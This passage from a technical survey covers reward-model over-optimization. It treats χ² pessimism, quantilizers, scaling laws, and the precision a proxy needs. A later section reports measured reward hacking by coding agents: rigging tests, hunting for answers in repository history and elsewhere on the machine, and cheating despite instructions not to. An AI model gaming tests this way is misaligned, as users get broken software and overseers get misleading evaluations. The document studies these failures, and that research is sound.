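By the coverage inequality, a policy's true utility is at least its expected proxy score minus √C·ε. An agent can therefore protect itself by choosing the policy for which a lower estimate of this kind is highest, a principle called pessimism. Huang and colleagues use a penalty proportional to C and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C_\pi - 1)$$

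where β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity C − 1 is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the policy and the reference distribution. The penalty works because, for any positive β, √C·ε is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β). Writing C for the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy π*, we get

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] &\ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C_\pi - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}\\
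&\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat U] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] - \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the agent's policy maximizes the penalized score. With β = ε/√C, the regret is at most 2√C·ε, which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor. For ε = 0.01 and C = 10, this bound is 0.063. Designers may get β wrong because they don't know C or ε exactly, but a β ten times too large or too small raises the bound only moderately, to 0.19.

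The best policy under this penalty gives each option the probability

$$\pi(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat U(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

Options that score below a cut-off λ get no probability. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose produces approximately this distribution without any further training:

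1. Draw n candidates from the base model and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the candidates' weights (the "max" term above) average 1.
3. Go through candidates in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The algorithm needs about √C/ε draws (316 in the example), times a logarithmic factor, to reach the bound. Any method needs at least about 1/ε draws. Extra draws don't weaken the guarantee as they do with best-of-n, because β limits the optimization and a larger n only makes the sampling more accurate. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n became less accurate as n grew, but this algorithm did not.

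At the junction, we can set β to 0.0077, based on an average error of 0.01 and a comparison policy that always sends both trains straight. With the spiked proxy, the pessimistic agent sends both trains straight 99.85% of the time and crashes them 0.15% of the time. That is 15 times the signallers' crash rate, but the regret is only 0.0013. A KL penalty with the same β causes a crash 98.5% of the time. The comparison is reasonably fair because half the χ² divergence nearly equals the KL divergence for policies close to the reference.

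The KL and χ² penalties behave differently for policies further from the reference policy. Suppose an agent always picks one option that has probability p under the reference policy. An average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/√p on that option. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, this maximum error grows tenfold. The KL divergence only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, while the χ² divergence grows about a hundredfold, from 99 to 9,999. As the option gets rarer, the possible error therefore grows faster than the KL penalty but more slowly than the χ² penalty.

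Huang and colleagues note that sampling from the KL-penalized policy by rejection can take about e^(1/β) draws. For β = 0.00316, the value for C = 10, that is more than 10¹³⁰ draws.

The idea began in training with *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024), which shows that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization when a model learns from a fixed set of human preferences. The paper adds a χ² penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimization, a standard training method. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy, not every policy the model might adopt.

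### When designers know only a correlation

A proxy may be in different units from the true utility, in which case its average error means little. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead assume that the two have a correlation of r under a reference policy's behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive as people do. But the agent trained on this proxy blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

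Their main theorem follows from the same inequality as before. Rescale U and Û so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then rU + √(1 − r²)·W, where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with U. Moving to policy π can change the average of W by at most √(C − 1), so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{C-1}\right)$$

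Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the agent has provably improved on the reference policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this result. They let an imaginary adversary choose the worst true utility that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible against it. The adversary's best choice leaves the agent with

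$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{C-1-\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U]\big)^2}$$

The subtracted square measures the part of the agent's movement that follows the proxy. The fixed correlation already determines that part's value, so the adversary can exploit only the rest.

The next table applies both formulas to an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring share of options. The proxy scores are normally distributed, and r is 0.9. All gains are in standard deviations. The last column shows the actual gain if true utility and error are both normal.

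| Share selected | C | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu, Sun and Zheng | Gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | −1.86 | −1.78 | 2.40 |

A correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees an improvement only under mild selection. If the errors are harmless, selecting the top 1% is the best of the four options, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether they are.

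For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Penalties in language-model training usually compare only the probabilities of actions. In a diabetes treatment simulator whose proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin, an agent can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

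Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the diabetes simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −72,600, and an agent trained with no penalty fell to −599,000. The best χ² penalty on actions gave −74,800, which was no better than the reference. The best χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward. A KL penalty on states and actions did about as well, at −48,900, and in a pandemic simulator a KL penalty gave the best result. In language-model training, the scores were 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 with no penalty. In these tests, the choice between penalizing actions alone and penalizing states and actions together mattered more than the choice between χ² and KL. The results for all the penalties are also better than designers could normally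 expect, because they come from the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which designers normally can't observe.

In five similar environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng's agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained by the earlier method. Neither guarantee covers an agent that enters states the reference policy never visits, because the correlation contains no information about those states and the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad.

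### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, is a simpler way to limit the multiplier. Suppose each option has a hidden cost c(x) that the proxy ignores, and that this cost is never negative. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference distribution does, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_x \pi_q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,c(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]}{q}$$

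This proof requires only the average error, which may be much smaller than the root-mean-square error. The spiked proxy overrates the signallers' choices by 0.0001 on average, so for q = 0.1 the expected error is at most 0.001. The coverage inequality uses the root-mean-square error of 0.01 and gives a looser bound of 0.032.

To see how to choose q, suppose the proxy scores of human plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one plan in a million causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000. The average hidden loss is then 0.001.

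| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The guarantee is best at q ≈ 0.045. An agent that instead takes the single highest-scoring plan gains at most 0.022 more in proxy score, but it could lose 1,000.

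According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, no method has a better guarantee than a quantilizer if designers know only the average cost under the reference distribution. If an agent makes some option m times likelier, all the cost might lie on that option, which would multiply the expected cost by m. Keeping the multiplier to 1/q therefore means making no option more than 1/q times likelier. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that limit by raising the top-scoring options to exactly 1/q times their reference probability until no probability is left for the others.

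Best-of-n with n = 1/q also multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q, and it is easier to run because it doesn't require finding where the top fraction begins. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, best-of-10 averages 0.91 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95.

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is essential. Suppose half of all options have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, but if the proxy scores the costly half higher, an agent with q = 0.5 loses 1,000 every time.

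The bound that limits a quantilizer's harm also limits its success. If people come up with a working plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization as a safety measure on similar grounds, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, useful or harmful, and so reduces performance too much. The paper presents training agents over short time horizons as more promising, since this avoids rewarding elaborate multi-step schemes without hurting performance on short tasks.

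*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple. The paper then discusses where a trusted distribution of actions could come from. Human behaviour is one candidate, but people don't know the average hidden harm of what they do, and for actions with far-reaching effects it could be very large.

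According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This can happen because the multipliers compound, among other ways. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, each of which people take 10% of the time. People cause it once in ten billion attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 could cause it every time. Quantilizing over whole ten-step plans limits the probability to one in a billion, but the agent gets only one tenfold improvement over human behaviour for the entire project.

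Another worry is that an agent told to do only well enough might build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the reference distribution. By the proof above, its probability of doing so is at most 1/q times the probability under that distribution.

### Distance alone does not rank methods

All these limits are upper bounds, so moving further from the reference distribution doesn't necessarily lead to larger errors. Wahi gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely under the reference distribution and all have a true reward of 0. The proxy wrongly gives the second output a reward of 1. One policy chooses the outputs with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and another with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the reference and the second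 only 0.013. But the proxy overestimates the first policy's reward by 0.15 on average and the second's by 0.40, because the first policy chooses the wrongly scored output less often than the reference does and the second chooses it more often. The coverage coefficients, 1.6 and 1.03, are also higher for the policy with the smaller error.

Which outputs a proxy overrates can also reverse a comparison between methods. Wahi calculates results for five outputs under two proxies. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that the base model rarely produces. Best-of-n then raises true utility from 0.31 to 0.68, before lowering it towards 0.10 as n grows. A more restricted method, which can shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60. The second proxy overrates the worst output, which the base model already produces half the time. In this case, best-of-n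 lowers true utility from the start, and the restricted method's limits give no protection, as it ends at 0.04.

The average error is 0.13 for the first proxy and 0.64 for the second. An agent that always chooses the worst output under the second proxy has a coverage coefficient of just 2, so the inequality limits its error to √2 × 0.64 ≈ 0.90, which is the error it actually makes.

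## Over-optimization measured in language models

Bounds on regret depend on the gap between the proxy and the true utility, and that gap is expensive to measure when the true utility is a matter of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true utility and trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores throughout.

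The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking whichever response the gold model scored higher as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They optimized the policy, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Gold scores are given in standard deviations from the original policy's average.

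### A curve and its peak

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimization continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula accurately predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

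The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). The next table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones.

| Candidates n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
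| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.81 |

The peak is broad, with a hundred candidates already giving 94% of the maximum gold score and a million still giving 81%. But regret grows much faster than the fall from the peak suggests, because the best available candidate keeps improving. If gold scores were normally distributed, the best of ten would average 1.54 and the best of a million 4.86, so regret would rise from 0.82 to 4.05.

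For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.01, about as high as before, but reaching it takes 16 nats of KL divergence. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

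### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. In the best-of-n formula, halving β without changing α doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Policy size mattered less than proxy size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

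Proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, though α and β did not vary with the amount of data in any simple way. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

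A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues in which penalized agents did much better than unpenalized ones, because those experiments compared agents at the end of training. An unpenalized agent stopped at the right moment might have done as well.

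Another option is to collect fresh labels during training and fit a new proxy. Gao and colleagues predict that k rounds of this raise the final gold score by βd ln k, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the predicted score from 1.01 to 1.72. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which retraining the reward model slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

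Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall after the peak, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped improving the answers.

### The gold model is also a proxy

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 candidates, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

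Most people would say the sponge is the right answer, but in this experiment the pothole counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the proxies share the gold model's mistakes, they will look more accurate than they would against human judgement.

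### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization and similar methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's preferences. There is no proxy score to watch, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these methods and seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

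Runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. The largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO, one of the three methods, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected response. The earlier formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, both fitted the win rates well, so these data are not enough to tell which form is better.

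Rafailov and colleagues trace over-optimization to responses missing from the data. Suppose the data contain two responses to a prompt, and people disagree about which is better. The training loss is lowest when the model gives both the same probability. The loss is the same whether the model gives each response 50% or gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all the probability on a third response that nobody has judged.

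For two of the three methods, a model's accuracy at predicting preferences also had little or no correlation with its win rate.

### How much optimization the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule for the effect of data, which the 2022 study lacked. It starts from a simple model with many possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. The training data consist of M comparisons, each showing which of two responses has the higher gold reward. Whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the rewards or which prompt will come up.

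The base policy knows nothing about rewards, so its choices average μ. An agent that has seen the comparisons and may move at most K nats from the base policy can improve on this by at most

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two quantities in the brackets come from separate arguments:

- **KL divergence.** For any positive t, moving K nats away from a policy that chooses blindly can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t makes this σ√(2K).
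- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The agent knows nothing about any other response, so the others are worth μ on average. At best it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the bound on the largest of many normal errors applies to these rewards too.

The next table gives the limit set by the data when 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt.

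| Comparisons M | Relevant responses compared | KL divergence worth using (nats) | Largest possible gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

Ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats of optimization, and each tenfold increase adds less to the gain than the last.

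An agent can come close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to rank them. The agent then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. A million comparisons rank only about 1,400 responses, but the gain depends on the logarithm of that number. When K and the amount of data are both large, the agent's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The gain grows in the same way if the labels are noisy and responses are ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

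Under this law, the achievable gain rises with √K and then levels off, whereas in the 2022 formulas the gold score peaks and then falls. The gain doesn't fall because the proof uses an ideal proxy, the posterior mean of each response's gold reward, and optimizing that proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward. A trained proxy can overrate unfamiliar responses, so too much optimization can reduce the gold score. The law therefore limits how high the peak can be but doesn't describe the fall after it.

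### Testing the data law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, about a third of them on coding, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then used it to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated the test with a Boltzmann optimizer.

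They fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peaks. The table shows each curve's R², the share of the variation it explains, for some of the settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Optimizer | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
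| 4 billion | Exact | Boltzmann | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. With exact labels, √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger proxies, by a small but statistically significant margin. With the smallest proxy the two curves fitted almost equally well, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

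The choice between √(ln M) and ln M matters more for extrapolation. If both curves agree on the improvement from 600 comparisons to 300,000, then going on to a billion would add 0.98 times that improvement under √(ln M) and 1.31 times under ln M, so progress is slow under both.

The law fitted well even though the gold scores were not quite normally distributed. In the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores were skewed towards low values. The experiment varied the data and took the best n each time, so it did not test the part of the law that describes how K and M combine. The researchers also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They suggest testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

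### School mathematics, where the true score is known

Researchers can measure over-optimization on mathematics problems without a gold model, because each answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with about 1,000 test questions, to compare best-of-n with their pessimistic algorithm, which penalizes χ² divergence. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and selected among them with four reward models.

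With the weakest reward model, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score kept rising. Under the pessimistic algorithm, both accuracy and the proxy score rose and then levelled off. The next table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model, with up to 8,192 candidates, for two base models.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
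|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-based | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-based | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism helps when the reward model is poor but can hurt performance when it is good. The comparison is biased towards pessimism, because the researchers tuned its penalty strength but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They note that best-of-n does about as well as pessimism when n is chosen properly, as their theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers.

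Kwa and colleagues had found no heavy tail in the scores of an OpenAssistant reward model of the same size. Over-optimization against such a model therefore supports their suspicion that errors depend on the quality of the response.

These losses are far smaller than the theory allows. With 8,192 candidates, the limit on the loss, √n times the average error, reaches 1 once the average error is about 0.011, so best-of-n could in principle have got every answer wrong. The largest loss in Huang and colleagues' tables of mathematics and chemistry tests was a fifth of the base model's accuracy. One reason is that a good reward model's errors may be harmless among the highest-scoring answers. On a problem the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so a large enough n always led to a right answer. Another reason is that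 the worst outcome in these tests is a wrong answer, which base models often give anyway, so nothing in GSM8K corresponds to the rare crash at the junction.

### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now train coding agents largely by rewarding any program that passes automated tests. An agent can pass such a test without doing the intended work, so the test is a proxy with a few very large errors. Getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend is called reward hacking, and the next table gives some measured rates of it. The first four come from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, and the last from *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation.

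| Who measured it, and where | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a testing organization, in 2025 | A frontier model | Attempts with reward hacking | 80% |
| METR, early version of the MirrorCode tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts in which the model tried to hack | About 80% |
| Cursor, a coding company, on SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful solutions that were looked up, not worked out | 63% |
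| Transluce, a research group, on real coding sessions | Various | Sessions with severe cheating | Nearly 2% |
| A benchmark of tool use | DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero | Exploits | 0.6% and 13.9% |

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates, because studies differ in what they count and in how much opportunity they give the model to cheat. For instance, METR chose tasks where hacking was possible, while most real sessions offer less reason to cheat. Instructions made little difference in METR's 2025 test. The hacking rate was 70% when the prompt told the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended.

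The rate at which models cheat on tests also doesn't measure regret, which depends on how they cheat and what the user wants. If a model copies a known fix for a bug, a user who only wants working software loses nothing, but the result is useless to someone measuring the model's ability. If the model rigs the test instead, the user gets a program that may not work.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though each found one company's models to be an exception, and a third study that found the opposite. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend by capability.

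Difficulty has a more consistent effect. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed the later versions of the code that contained the answers. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history first and then, in some cases, the rest of the machine. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, so a test on easy tasks would underestimate how often a model cheats on hard ones.

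Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that accidentally contain the answers. The two DeepSeek models are consistent with training having an effect, since R1-Zero is a version of V3 with extra reinforcement learning and its rate was 23 times as high. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero, those results also link reinforcement learning to more hacking. But models differ in many ways besides their training, and one pair from a single company can't show how much hacking each extra step of optimization adds.

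## How precise a utility function must be for a given deployment

A coding agent that cheats on a test does little harm if a programmer reviews its code before anyone uses it, but much more if the agent installs the code on a thousand servers before the review. The same proxy can therefore be accurate enough for one deployment and far too inaccurate for another. To find the accuracy a deployment needs, designers can set the largest regret they would tolerate and solve the regret bounds for the error.

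### What makes a deployment broad

Deployment breadth has four components: how many options the agent searches, how far its choices are from the situations where people tested the proxy, how many steps each task takes, and how many decisions the agent makes before anyone can correct it.

A wider search can also take the agent further from tested situations. The coverage coefficient C measures that distance, and for best-of-n it is at most n.

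That distance grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step an agent picks at random from the better-scoring half of the actions a person might take. C is then 2 for a single step and, if the steps are independent, 2²⁰ (about a million) for a 20-step task.

Failures accumulate over steps too. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps. The calculation assumes independent failures, which the paper calls optimistic because one error can cause others. But the assumption can also be pessimistic. If an agent fails at every step of one task in 20 and succeeds at every step of the rest, its success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of tasks.

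The delay before correction matters because an uncorrected error can recur. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI that its developers keep retraining on its recent decisions. If a single decision can lose at most ρ utility, the AI makes k decisions before retraining catches up, and it makes T decisions in total, Christiano's target is a total loss of the order of ρk√T, compared with an AI that always acts as people want. The worst possible loss is ρT, so meeting the target limits the loss to k/√T of the worst case, ignoring constant factors. Over 100 million decisions, that is 10% for k = 1,000 and 1% for k = 100.

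When ρk is small, good average accuracy is enough, because retraining fixes new kinds of mistake before they do much harm. This works only if the training objective is right, since retraining on a faulty utility function repeats its faults. The bound is provable only for convex problems, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He adds that a series of small decisions can still end badly if people don't understand what the AI is doing.

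### The error allowed for a regret of 0.01

The next table gives the largest error that keeps regret to about 0.01 when utility runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure of error | Deployment | Error allowed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | One choice among any number of options | 0.005 | The limit holds for every option, however rare |
| Uniform error in the reward per step | Many steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.00005 | Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the tolerance is 0.01 units of total return |
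| Average error | C = 1 | 0.01 | Testers measured the error on the reference distribution, and it may be concentrated anywhere |
| Average error | C = 100 | 0.001 | As for C = 1 |
| Average error | C = 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | As for C = 1 |
| Wrong share of the reference distribution | Best of 1,000 draws | 0.00001 | Wrong scores can take any value, and all other scores are exact |
| Wrong share of all outcomes | 20 two-way switches, unlimited optimization | Below 0.00000095 | All 1,048,576 settings count equally, and none is perfect |
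| Average size of an unbounded, heavy-tailed error | Ever stricter selection | No positive amount | The error is independent of true utility, which has a thinner tail |

For the agent that acts over many steps, the allowed error depends on whether designers state the tolerable loss as a share of the total return or as a fixed amount. Total return can reach 100, so if they would accept a loss of 1% of that range, the allowed error per step is again 0.005. The stricter figure applies if a loss of 0.01 matters however much the agent earns elsewhere.

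The average error figures are the tolerance divided by √C, from the coverage inequality. At these levels, regret against the best policy with the same coverage can be twice the tolerance, so a strict guarantee needs half the error shown. Designers can't relax the requirement much further without extra knowledge. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues implies that no method can guarantee a regret of 0.01 once the average error exceeds 0.04/√C, which is 0.004 for C = 100 and 0.00004 for C = 1,000,000.

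The threshold that Cross and colleagues proved allows no wrong settings for the 20 switches. A heavy-tailed error is worse, because it stays heavy-tailed even when designers shrink it a thousandfold. The agent's choices still become no better than random, but only under stricter selection.

All of these are worst-case requirements. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of true utility, the agent loses 1% of its possible gain when the spread of the errors is about 14% of the spread of the true utilities. Designers who know that the errors meet these conditions can accept far larger errors than the table allows.

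### Certifying the precision by testing

If a proxy fails on a fraction p of cases, it passes m independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is about 5% when p = 3/m. So m tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/m.

A proxy that is wrong on a share p of the reference distribution has an average error of at most √p. By the same rule, showing that the average error is below ε takes about 3/ε² tests, and the proxy's score must be exactly right in all of them. For a regret of 0.01, that is 30,000 × C tests.

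| Requirement | Tests without a failure | Working years for one judge, at one test per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of 0.01 | 30,000 | 0.25 |
| Average error of 0.001 | 3 million | 25 |
| Average error of 0.00001 | 30 billion | 250,000 |
| Wrong share of 0.00001 | 300,000 | 2.5 |
| Wrong share below one in 1,048,576 | 3.1 million | 26 |

Uniform error has no row in this table because random tests can't certify it.

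The people who rate outcomes have to be precise too. If their ratings of the same outcome vary by about 0.1, it takes 100 million ratings to estimate that outcome's average to within 0.00001. Even then, the average includes any error that all the raters share.

Current test sets are much smaller than the table requires. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets that developers use to support safety claims. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, we can conclude only that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%. For the largest of the eight, with 2,100 questions, the same result would give a limit of 0.14%, about 140 times the wrong share allowed for a search of 1,000 candidates.

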